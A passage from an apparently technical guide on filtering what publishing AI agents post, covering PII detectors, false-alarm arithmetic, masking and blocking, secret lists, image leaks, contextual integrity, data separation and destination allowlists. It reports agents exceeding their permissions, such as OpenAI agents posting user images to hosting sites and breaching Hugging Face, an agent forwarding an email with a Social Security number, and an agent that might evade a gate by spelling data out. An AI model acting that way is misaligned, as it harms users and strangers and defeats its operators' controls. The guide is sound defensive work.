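The pattern handles only the first address correctly. To catch the second, the filter can replace "at" and "dot" with "@" and "." before it searches. But this also turns "Look at example dot com" into "Look@example.com", which matches too. A sensible compromise is to search both versions and treat a match found only in the rewritten one as weaker evidence.

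To let the press contact's address through, the filter needs an allow list of addresses that the operator has approved for publication. The list should contain full addresses, because allowing every address at example.org would also release those of individual employees.

Some strings look like email addresses but don't belong to anyone. Programmers use "git@github.com" to fetch code from GitHub, for example, so a coding agent may write it often. When an agent sends email, every message has an address in its recipient field, so the filter should check the subject and body and leave the recipient to the contact limits described earlier.

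### Checking phone and card numbers

A North American phone number has ten digits, and neither the area code nor the three digits after it can start with 0 or 1. This rule rejects the computer timestamp 1770000000 (February 2, 2026), but it is a weak test because 64% of random ten-digit strings pass it (0.8 × 0.8). A filter that accepts numbers from every country rejects even fewer strings.

Card numbers have a stronger check, the Luhn checksum. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The total must be a multiple of 10. For 4111 1111 1111 1111, the doubled digits add up to 22 and the others to 8:

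22 + 8 = 30

The first number passes, but 1234 5678 9012 3456 fails because its total is 64. Only one random string of digits in ten passes, so the check removes most order numbers and other long numbers. But passing shows only that a number is well formed. The first number, for example, is a well-known test number that no customer has on a card.

A match that fails its checksum can still be harmful, since the agent may have mistyped one digit of a real number. The redaction software that Pdf Tools documents can be set either to reject such a match or to lower its score. Lowering the score is safer for a publishing gate if a person reviews uncertain cases.

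### Names and addresses

No pattern can cover every name, so filters use a trained model to find names. Privacy Filter, which OpenAI released in April 2026, is a free model small enough to run on a laptop. It detects eight categories of data, including private people's names, addresses and phone numbers, as well as account numbers and secrets such as passwords.

The model uses the text on both sides of each token (a word or piece of a word) to estimate whether the token begins, continues or ends an item in one of the categories, is a whole item, or belongs to none. A second step then selects the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole text, so that the filter doesn't mark only half a name. The operator can adjust this step to mark more or less text.

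In a test on invented examples, OpenAI (2026) found that Privacy Filter caught 92% of phone numbers when a clue such as "my home number is" came first, 57% when the clue came afterwards, and 32% when there was no clue. It caught at least 96% of email addresses in every case. Street addresses were the weakest category, and the filter caught at most 41% of them.

Privacy Filter also detects some disguised personal data. It caught 98% of web and email addresses written with forms such as "[dot]", though this test had only 85 examples. Recall was 67% for numbers spelled out and 63% for text with odd spacing. A filter can partly repair odd spacing by normalising the text first.

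### What Presidio detected on Moltbook

Brach and colleagues used Presidio to mask personal data in their collection of Moltbook posts and comments before releasing it. Presidio flagged possible personal data in 12,435 (0.47%) of 2,663,967 text fields, such as titles and comments, but these detections are not confirmed leaks.

| Type of data | Detections | Harmless text that could match |
|---|---|---|
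| Cryptocurrency wallet address | 7,203 | An address posted to receive payments |
| Phone number | 3,240 | A company's public number |
| Email address | 2,176 | A press contact |
| US Social Security number | 541 | Another nine-digit number |
| Password | 140 | "Password: required" |
| Access key | 48 | A placeholder in a tutorial |

The other 25 detections included seven possible seed phrases, lists of words that give control of a cryptocurrency wallet. More than half of all detections were wallet addresses, which people often publish deliberately. Brach and colleagues acknowledge that automatic masking misses some sensitive data and masks some harmless text, but they don't estimate how many errors it makes.

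The true number of access keys could be higher or lower than 48, because the count depends on the pattern used to find them. Brach and colleagues wrote their own, which matches "sk-" followed by 20 to 100 letters, digits, hyphens or underscores. Many OpenAI keys have this form, but so does the placeholder "sk-your-api-key-goes-here". As printed in the paper, the pattern would also match part of "task-scheduling-and-monitoring", because "task" ends in "sk". It would miss keys with other prefixes, including Stripe's, which begin with "sk" and an underscore.

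The search also left out names and street addresses, so 0.47% is not an estimate of the share of Moltbook texts that contained any personal data.

### Which detections researchers could check

Zerhoudi and colleagues searched their larger Moltbook dataset with patterns and then tried to validate the results. Their scripts sent access keys from known services to those services to see whether the keys worked. They checked card numbers with methods such as the Luhn checksum.

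They found no true positives, but that result covers only some of the data types.

| Type of data | Different values found | Result of validation |
|---|---|---|
| Private keys, and AWS, GitHub, Google Cloud and Stripe keys | 14 | None valid |
| Card numbers | 159 | None valid |
| Email addresses | 1,237 | Could not determine |
| Passwords | 55 | Could not determine |
| Generic keys and login tokens | 24 | Could not determine |

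The paper describes a search for phone numbers but reports no results from it. Its finding therefore doesn't show whether the phone numbers and email addresses that Presidio detected were private. The researchers also note that several keys were already days old when they tested them. A key that worked when an agent posted it might have been cancelled by then, possibly because its owner noticed the leak.

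The card numbers were probably not random digits. About 16 of 159 random numbers should pass the Luhn check, and the chance of none passing is about one in 19 million. Either most of the card numbers were made-up examples like 1234 5678 9012 3456, or the researchers applied a further test.

The two studies found similar rates of email addresses. Brach and colleagues' figures work out to 0.09 detections per 100 posts and comments, and Zerhoudi and colleagues' to 0.10. In the larger dataset, each address appeared more than six times on average. This repetition suggests that many were public contacts or part of copied text, since an agent that leaks its owner's address would probably do so only once or twice.

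### Why most flagged posts can be harmless

Suppose that 0.1% of an agent's posts contain personal data that should stay private. The filter has a recall of 95%, and it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless posts. Out of 100,000 posts:

- 100 contain private data, and the filter flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 are harmless, and the filter flags 999 of them.

The filter's precision is therefore

95 ÷ (95 + 999) ≈ 8.7%

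More than nine in ten flags are false alarms, although the filter is right about 99% of the posts. Harmless posts are so common that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than there are leaks to find. In general, with a share of leaks π, recall r and false-alarm rate f, precision is

rπ ÷ (rπ + f(1 − π))

| Share of posts with private data | Precision at 1% false alarms | Precision at 0.1% false alarms |
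|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 49% |
| 1% | 49% | 91% |
| 10% | 91% | 99% |

Reducing false alarms helps far more than improving recall. Perfect recall would raise the share of flags that are correct from 8.7% to only 9.1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

The same calculation applies to the medical-advice classifier in the previous section. Its precision was 79% at the middle threshold on a test set in which a fifth of the drafts contained medical advice. If only 1% of an agent's real drafts contained medical advice, precision would fall to about 13%.

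A false-alarm rate of 1% is too pessimistic for a narrow filter. Presidio flagged only 0.47% of the Moltbook fields, so even if every detection was wrong, its false-alarm rate there can't have been much higher than 0.47%. But that search left out names, which would have added many more flags.

Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, adjusted four detectors, including Privacy Filter and one of their own, so that each wrongly flagged a given type of data in at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. On two sets of test examples, the detectors then found 98% to 100% of email addresses and 81% to 99.5% of phone numbers. Because the limit applied to each type separately, a filter covering all twelve types in the study could still raise false alarms on up to 1.2% of texts.

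### Masking, blocking or holding

If the gate blocked every post flagged in the example above, it would stop more than ten harmless posts for each leak. Masking does less harm because a false alarm removes only a few characters and the rest of the post still goes out. It works well for most email addresses and phone numbers.

Masking a phone number sometimes removes the most useful part of a post. For example, a first-aid post that tells readers to call a poison helpline is of little use without the number, so the operator should put such numbers on the allow list.

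Holding flagged posts for human review is practical for one agent. At 216 comments a day, the filter in the example would flag about 2.4, which would take 12 minutes to review at five minutes each. About once every five days, a flagged comment would be a real leak, and the filter would miss a leak about every three months. A large platform can't hold every flagged post for human review. At Moltbook's late-February rate of 31,629 posts a day, the filter would flag 346, and reviewing them would take almost 29 hours.

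For credentials, blocking is safer than masking, because masking has to cover the whole key. When OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on passwords and keys in computer code, it scored 0.84 out of 1 when each token counted separately, but only 0.62 when the start and end of each secret had to be exactly right. Masking could therefore leave part of a key visible. A real key in a draft also shows that the agent has read a secret it may repeat elsewhere, so the operator needs to find out how that happened. Blocking would stop few drafts, since the 48 detections in more than 2.6 million fields suggest that keys are rare.

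These defaults would suit most publishing agents.

| What the filter finds | Action |
|---|---|
| A key or password | Block the post and alert the operator |
| An email address or phone number that is not on the allow list | Mask it |
| A weak match, or one found only after rewriting the text | Hold the post |
| The name or street address of a private person | Hold the post |

Applying different actions to different types of data only works if the filter labels the data correctly. In an example from Hsu and Berlin, one detector labelled a card number in a German sentence as a tax number, and another labelled it as a phone number. With the second detector, a gate that blocks card numbers but masks phone numbers would have masked the card number instead of blocking it.

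The gate should tell the agent which type of data it found without repeating the data, because the error message may end up in the agent's notes. An agent trying to finish its task might resubmit the draft with the phone number spelled out in words. After one failed retry, the gate should pass the draft to a person.

### How the tools score on unfamiliar text

Detectors usually do worse on text unlike the examples their developers had in mind. The table gives precision first and recall second.

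| Tool | Tested by | Familiar or clean text | Unfamiliar or messy text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Filter | OpenAI | 94% / 98% | 41% / 80% |
| Privacy Filter | Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter* | 86% / 85% | 32% / 82% |
| Presidio | Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap* | 76% / 89% | 74% / 78% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model | Zafar and Nowaczyk | 93% / 92% | 92% / 79% |

Readers can't use the rows to rank the tools because the tests used different texts and scoring rules. OpenAI counted individual tokens, and Uppala required the exact start and end of each item. Zafar and Nowaczyk accepted any overlap of the right type, so their scores may overstate how well the masking would work in practice.

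Uppala compared Privacy Filter and Presidio on the same texts using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. On general examples, Privacy Filter scored 0.86 and Presidio scored 0.43. On medical examples, Privacy Filter scored 0.46 and Presidio scored 0.27.

Privacy Filter's low precision on unfamiliar text is partly due to how the tests define personal data. Both tests used SPY, a set of invented legal questions and medical consultations that labels only the author's own details. If the author names a neighbour and Privacy Filter marks the name, this counts as an error. A publishing agent should protect the neighbour too, so some of these errors would be correct decisions when filtering its output.

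Training on examples similar to the text being filtered can close most of the gap. OpenAI trained Privacy Filter further on a tenth of the SPY training examples, and both precision and recall rose to 96%. An operator whose agent writes about one subject could do the same with a few hundred labelled drafts, though the model would also learn any mistakes in the labels.

Independent results vary even on simple text. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) measured 62% precision and 63% recall for Privacy Filter on the 100 examples that come with it. Dates caused 44.5% of the false alarms, so an operator whose agent announces public events might want the filter to ignore dates.

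An average can also hide large differences between types of data. In Zafar and Nowaczyk's test, Presidio still found every Social Security number and 95% of email addresses in messy text, such as sentences without punctuation, but its recall for locations fell from 73% to 46%. The small language model returned unusable output for 14 of the 560 messy examples. A gate should treat such output as a failed check and block the post.

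Presidio does especially badly when the data is incomplete or disguised. *REDACT* (2026) found that Presidio caught 2% of partial mentions and 7% of disguised ones. It caught 7% of the most sensitive data, while the general-purpose language models GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 74% and 77%.

Using a large model as the filter creates a privacy risk if the model runs on another company's servers, because each draft leaves the operator's computer before anyone has checked it. This matters less if the agent already runs on that company's model. Presidio and Privacy Filter can both run locally.

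A filter's speed rarely matters for a single agent, but it can matter for a platform. Moltbook's busiest day had 2.2 million comments, an average of about 25 a second. On one powerful graphics processor, Privacy Filter handled about six texts a second and Hsu and Berlin's smaller detector handled about 60. The test texts were chatbot conversations, which are probably longer than most comments, so both might process comments faster.

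No tool can fully settle which data is private. In *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) compared the labels in their test documents with the choices of 85 people. They agreed with 89% of the labels for data that should always be hidden and 94% of those for safe text, but only 48% of those for data whose sensitivity depends on the context. For example, a phone number is harmless in a public directory but not in a medical record. Operators therefore need to write down their own rules for such cases before they measure a filter's errors.

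### Matching a list of known secrets

An operator can give the gate a list of the owner's private contact details, passwords and keys, and have it search every draft for them. This check doesn't require a general detector.

The comparison should ignore differences in format. For a phone number, the gate can remove everything except digits and compare the last ten, so "+1 (212) 555-0123" and "212.555.0123" count as the same number. It should ignore capitalization in email addresses. For a long key, it can search for any 12 consecutive characters from it, which also catches a key the agent has cut short.

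For the items on the list, exact matching is usually more reliable than general detection because it doesn't require working out what a string means. Privacy Filter missed about two-thirds of phone numbers that appeared without a clue to what they were, but exact matching finds a listed number without such a clue. It also finds a listed password that looks like an ordinary word. Long, distinctive strings rarely cause false alarms, since a random 40-character key will practically never appear by chance.

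Short or common entries can cause false matches. A four-digit PIN of 2026 would match every mention of the year, and an owner named Grace Park might share her name with a real park. The operator can leave the PIN off the list and hold posts that match the name.

Such a list could have stopped TomWikiAssist from naming its operator on Wikipedia, but only if the agent had the right name. A list of the owner's details doesn't protect strangers, so the operator still needs a general filter.

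The list is a risk because it puts the sensitive values in one file. If the agent can read the file, it might publish it by mistake, or another agent might trick it into doing so. The list should therefore be kept outside the agent's workspace, and the gate's logs should record which entry matched but not its value. The proxy that IMDA recommends is a good place for the check because it may already hold the real keys and so would not need another copy. If the agent has only placeholders, it also has no real keys to leak.

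The operator can store hashes instead of the original values. A hash is a short code that software can calculate from a value but can't directly turn back into it. The gate hashes anything in a draft that looks like a phone number, email address or key, and checks whether the result is on the list. This works well for long random keys. But there are only 10 billion ten-digit phone numbers, so someone who obtained the list could recover the numbers by hashing every possibility, which would take ten seconds at a billion per second. For phone numbers and email addresses, the operator should use a keyed hash, which requires a secret key to calculate, and store the secret key on a separate machine.

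A company with thousands of customers could use a Bloom filter, a compact table built from hashes. It never misses a value on the list but occasionally flags one that isn't on it. Microsoft uses Bloom filters, along with patterns and trained models, in Purview, its product for classifying company data. Someone who stole the table could still test guesses against it, so it needs the same protection as a list of hashes.

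The operator can put a fake key in the agent's files and add it to the list. The key opens nothing, so it is safe to store and does no harm if it leaks. Finding it in a draft shows that the agent is copying private files into its posts. The operator can also ask the agent to publish the fake key from time to time, to check that the gate still blocks it.

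## Leaks that a text filter cannot see

Personal-data filters search text for names, numbers and keys. They can't detect what a photograph shows, and they often miss private facts stated in ordinary words.

### Images from ChatGPT users

OpenAI keeps a public page about its review of agent misbehaviour, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. On September 25, 2026, it added an entry about training and evaluation data that agents in its research environment had sent to outside services. Most of the data did not come from users, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). But OpenAI had found 53 instances in which agents posted users' images to image-hosting sites. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, called this the first publicly known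 case of the company's agents mishandling user data.

ChatGPT users had uploaded the 53 leaked images from accounts whose data OpenAI could use for training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*, reports that OpenAI removes account details from such data, then uses a version of its Privacy Filter to remove names, contact details and account numbers. OpenAI leaves out business customers' data unless an administrator has opted in. Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users*, reports that the agents apparently found the images in the training data.

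The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) says these users agreed to training, while Mills writes that they had not opted out. Mills's wording is more careful, because users have to turn off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" to opt out, and some have probably never looked at it.

Constantin reports that OpenAI declined to say when the posts were made or to confirm whether the pictures show any real people. The number of images is also uncertain because one case could involve several, according to The Brussels Times. The total may rise as OpenAI works backwards through its logs, month by month.

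The hosting sites had removed most of the images by late September, and OpenAI was still trying to get the rest taken down. The links were unlisted, so the sites did not show them publicly, but anyone who has an unlisted link can usually open it. Such links are hard to guess. If a link ends in seven random letters and digits, counting capitals separately, there are 62^7, or about 3.5 trillion, possibilities, and someone trying ten a second would need about 200 years to find one of 53 images. The greater danger is that an agent passes the link on or leaves it on another public page.

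OpenAI told reporters that it cannot link the images back to user accounts. This protects the users' identities inside the company, but it also makes it hard for OpenAI to warn the people affected.

The leaks happened before OpenAI added safeguards in response to its agents' July breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists these safeguards, including more isolated sandboxes (closed computing environments for agents), tighter limits on internet access, and more monitoring of the models' written reasoning. The company has also begun testing whether data can get out and writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to run. The limits on internet access matter most for this kind of leak because they can stop an upload regardless of what the picture shows.

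### What a filter would have checked

When an agent uploads a picture, it typically gets back a link made of the site's name and some random characters. A search for email addresses and phone numbers would find nothing in that link. The agent might not treat the upload as publishing. For example, some online tools accept a picture only as a link, so an agent may put it on a hosting site just to use the tool.

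Software can extract any writing from the picture and run the text filter on that, but many private images contain no writing.

| Image | Text filter on the post | Text filter on writing in the image | Face detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A letter showing a phone number | Misses it | Probably finds the number | Misses it |
| A portrait | Misses it | Misses it | Probably flags it |
| A rash on someone's arm | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
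| The front of someone's home | Misses it | May find a house number | Misses it |

A face detector would also flag press photographs and film posters, so an operator would still need a person to decide which faces are private. A photo file can also contain metadata showing when and where it was taken. A gate can delete that metadata from every file without interpreting the image.

An operator that knows which images are private can compare outgoing pictures with them. An ordinary hash changes completely if the agent resizes the picture. A perceptual hash is a code based on the picture's pattern of light and dark, so a resized copy gets nearly the same code. Suppose each code has 64 bits and the gate counts two codes as a match if they differ in at most five. About 8.3 million codes are that close to any given code, so the chance that a random one matches is

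8.3 million ÷ 2^64 ≈ 4.5 × 10^−13

About one unrelated picture in 2,200 would match an entry in a list of a billion private images by chance. The real rate would be higher because pictures resemble one another more than random codes do. The method could also miss a heavily cropped copy, but it finds a listed photograph of a rash as easily as a listed portrait.

Most publishing agents have a simpler option. If an agent's job is to write text comments, its gate can refuse every file upload.

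### Private facts in ordinary words

Suppose an agent writes in a public thread, "My owner can't look at this until Thursday because she's at her brother's sentencing." A filter would find nothing to mask, as with the earlier draft about an owner's bipolar disorder, but a link in the agent's profile could reveal whose brother is being sentenced.

Several harmless details can also identify someone together. Suppose an agent mentions over a month that its owner lives in a city of 500,000 people, works as a dentist, has twins and cycles to work. If one resident in 2,000 is a dentist, one in 50 has twins and one in five cycles to work, and these facts are independent, the expected number of residents who fit is

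500,000 ÷ 2,000 ÷ 50 ÷ 5 = 1

These proportions are invented, but the problem is general. A gate that checks each post separately would approve all four details. To catch the combination, it would need to compare each draft with everything the agent had already published.

Other agents can make such disclosures more likely. *Got a Secret? LLM Agents Can't Keep It* (2026) studied agents in a simulated community, where disclosures by some agents led others to disclose more. Explicit instructions to redact private information did not reliably prevent this. A plausible explanation is that language models tend to continue the pattern of the text they are given, so a thread full of personal stories makes another one more likely. An operator who tests an agent alone, one question at a time, may therefore underestimate how much it will reveal on a busy forum.

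Whether an agent leaks data can also depend on how a request is worded. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers spent two weeks trying to provoke misbehavior in agents that had email accounts and other tools. One agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number contained in an email, but when asked to forward the whole email, it did so without removing the personal details.

A filter could have caught the Social Security number, which has a fixed format, but only if it checked the entire outgoing message, including quoted text and attachments, and not just the lines the agent wrote. It would probably have missed a description of a family quarrel further down the same email. An operator can reduce the risk by disabling forwarding and making the agent write a new message with only what the recipient needs, although the agent could still copy too much.

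### The same fact in two settings

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why a list of private topics can't settle these cases. In her account, sharing information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting where it was first shared. Those norms depend on who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind it is, and the terms on which the sender got it.

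Take the fact that an employee, Maya, is pregnant. She has told her manager, who uses an agent to handle email.

| Who tells whom | Purpose | Appropriate? |
|---|---|---|
| Maya tells her manager | To plan her leave | Yes |
| The manager's agent tells the payroll office | To arrange her pay | Yes |
| The manager's agent tells a customer | To explain a delay | No |

The sentence "Maya is pregnant" could appear word for word in all three messages. A filter that always blocks it would disrupt the payroll request, and one that always allows it would let the agent tell the customer. The agent could give the customer a new delivery date without mentioning Maya.

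The theory also explains why permission to train on an image doesn't settle whether an agent may post it. A user might upload a photograph of a rash to ask what it is, and let OpenAI use the picture to improve its models. Neither choice gives permission to put the picture on a hosting site. Constantin reports that OpenAI called the posting "not an appropriate use of this data".

To apply these norms at a gate, a checker needs to know where each fact came from and on what terms it was shared, and a draft rarely contains that information. A language model could judge clear cases if it also saw the original message and the recipient's role. People often disagree about less clear cases, as the low agreement on context-dependent data in *RedactionBench* suggests. Norms also change. Once Maya has announced her pregnancy publicly, the same message to a customer does much less harm.

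An operator can avoid many of these judgements by controlling what the agent can read and where it can send anything.

### Keeping private data out of reach

An agent can't leak a file it has never read. A forum agent that discusses gardening needs no access to its owner's inbox, calendar or photographs. The operator can instead give it a page of approved facts, such as the local climate and the plants in the owner's garden. A person can check 30 such facts in a few minutes, but nobody will check 20,000 old emails to make sure each is safe to quote.

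The operator should set this limit in the agent's account permissions and not rely on an instruction to stay out of the inbox.

This control is more limiting when the agent needs private data to do its job. An email assistant, for example, has to read email to answer it. Similarly, OpenAI can't train a model to understand users' pictures without giving the training system some pictures. In those cases, the operator can leave the data in place and remove the agent's ability to send anything outside. This restriction has little effect on agents that need neither open internet access nor posting tools.

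Business data raises the same problem even when nobody uses it for training. Conrad Stosz, a researcher at Transluce, told Mills that an agent with access to sensitive information could plausibly reveal some of it while following a company's instruction.

Willison, the programmer who reconstructed the Rob Pike email, has warned about the "lethal trifecta" of an agent having access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can hide instructions in the content that make the agent send out the data. The image leaks suggest that private data and an outside connection can be enough for a leak, since nothing in OpenAI's disclosure indicates that an attacker asked for the pictures.

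### Separating private work from public posting

Operators who want both an assistant that reads their mail and an agent that posts in public can run two agents with separate accounts, files and memories. The private agent cannot post, and the public agent cannot access private files.

The separation fails if the two share a notes file. An OpenClaw agent loads its workspace at the start of a session, so a note written on Monday about the sentencing could be in the model's context when it posts on Tuesday. Using two personality files in the same workspace would not solve this.

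The agents may still need to exchange some information. Suppose the public agent is arranging a meeting and needs to know when its owner is free. The private agent could fill in a form that accepts only a date and one of 48 half-hour slots. Software can reject anything else, so the form has no room for the reason the owner is busy. A free-text box would let the private agent add "she's at her brother's sentencing", and the public agent could then repeat it.

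One agent can both read private files and post publicly if software tracks what it has read. Each file gets a label, such as "public" or "private". A session starts as public and becomes private as soon as the agent opens a private file. After that, the agent can't post until a person approves the text. The guardrail only has to check the session's label and can do so without analyzing the draft.

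Such a system can be frustrating because an agent that opens one private email in the morning may be unable to post for the rest of the day, even about gardening. Starting a new session with no private notes restores its ability to post. The label also has to follow any summary the agent saves, or rewriting a private email could turn it into a public note.

Keeping an agent away from private files protects its operator's data much better than it protects strangers. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, gathered its material about him from public pages, so this separation would not have prevented the attack.

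### Allowing only listed destinations

A destination list names the places where an agent may send data, and the proxy at the network exit blocks everything else. It would have blocked the image-hosting sites unless OpenAI had a reason to list them. The operator doesn't have to predict every harmful site, which would be impossible because new ones keep appearing.

Acceptable content can become a leak if it is sent to the wrong destination. In one case, an OpenAI model posted results to GitHub instead of an internal channel. A personal-data filter isn't designed to stop a table of test results, and a reviewer who saw only the text might also approve it. An allowlist containing only the internal channel would have blocked the post without any check of the results.

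Allowlist entries have to be specific. Many coding agents need GitHub to download code, so an operator might list the whole site and accidentally allow public posts there too. Private and public areas can also share a site. According to OpenAI, agents in the Hugging Face breach copied some private evaluation data hosted there into a public dataset on the same platform. A list that allowed all traffic to Hugging Face would not have distinguished between the private and public areas.

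| Entry on the list | What it allows | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| All of GitHub | Downloads, comments and uploads to any project | The agent can publish anywhere on the site |
| Downloads from GitHub | Reading public code | A request can still carry data in its address |
| Uploads to one private project | Saving work where colleagues can see it | Someone may later make the project public |
| One internal channel | Reporting results to its members | The channel may have more members than the operator realises |

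To enforce the narrower entries, the proxy has to identify the project and action in each request, which the site's name alone doesn't show. Alternatively, the operator can give the agent a credential that works for only one project. The operator should also check regularly who can read each listed destination, because a private project can become public without any change to the list.

An agent that researches unfamiliar questions may need access to thousands of sites, too many for a short list. As DseWiki showed, even access intended only for reading can allow writing. An operator can let that agent search widely but give it no private data, and use a second agent, restricted to a few internal services, to handle private files.

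A publishing agent's list of approved destinations includes at least one that is public by design. The list can stop the agent from uploading a photograph to an unknown hosting site, but it will still let the agent post the remark about the sentencing to the approved forum. The agent also needs separate files and memory, so that it never has access to that remark.
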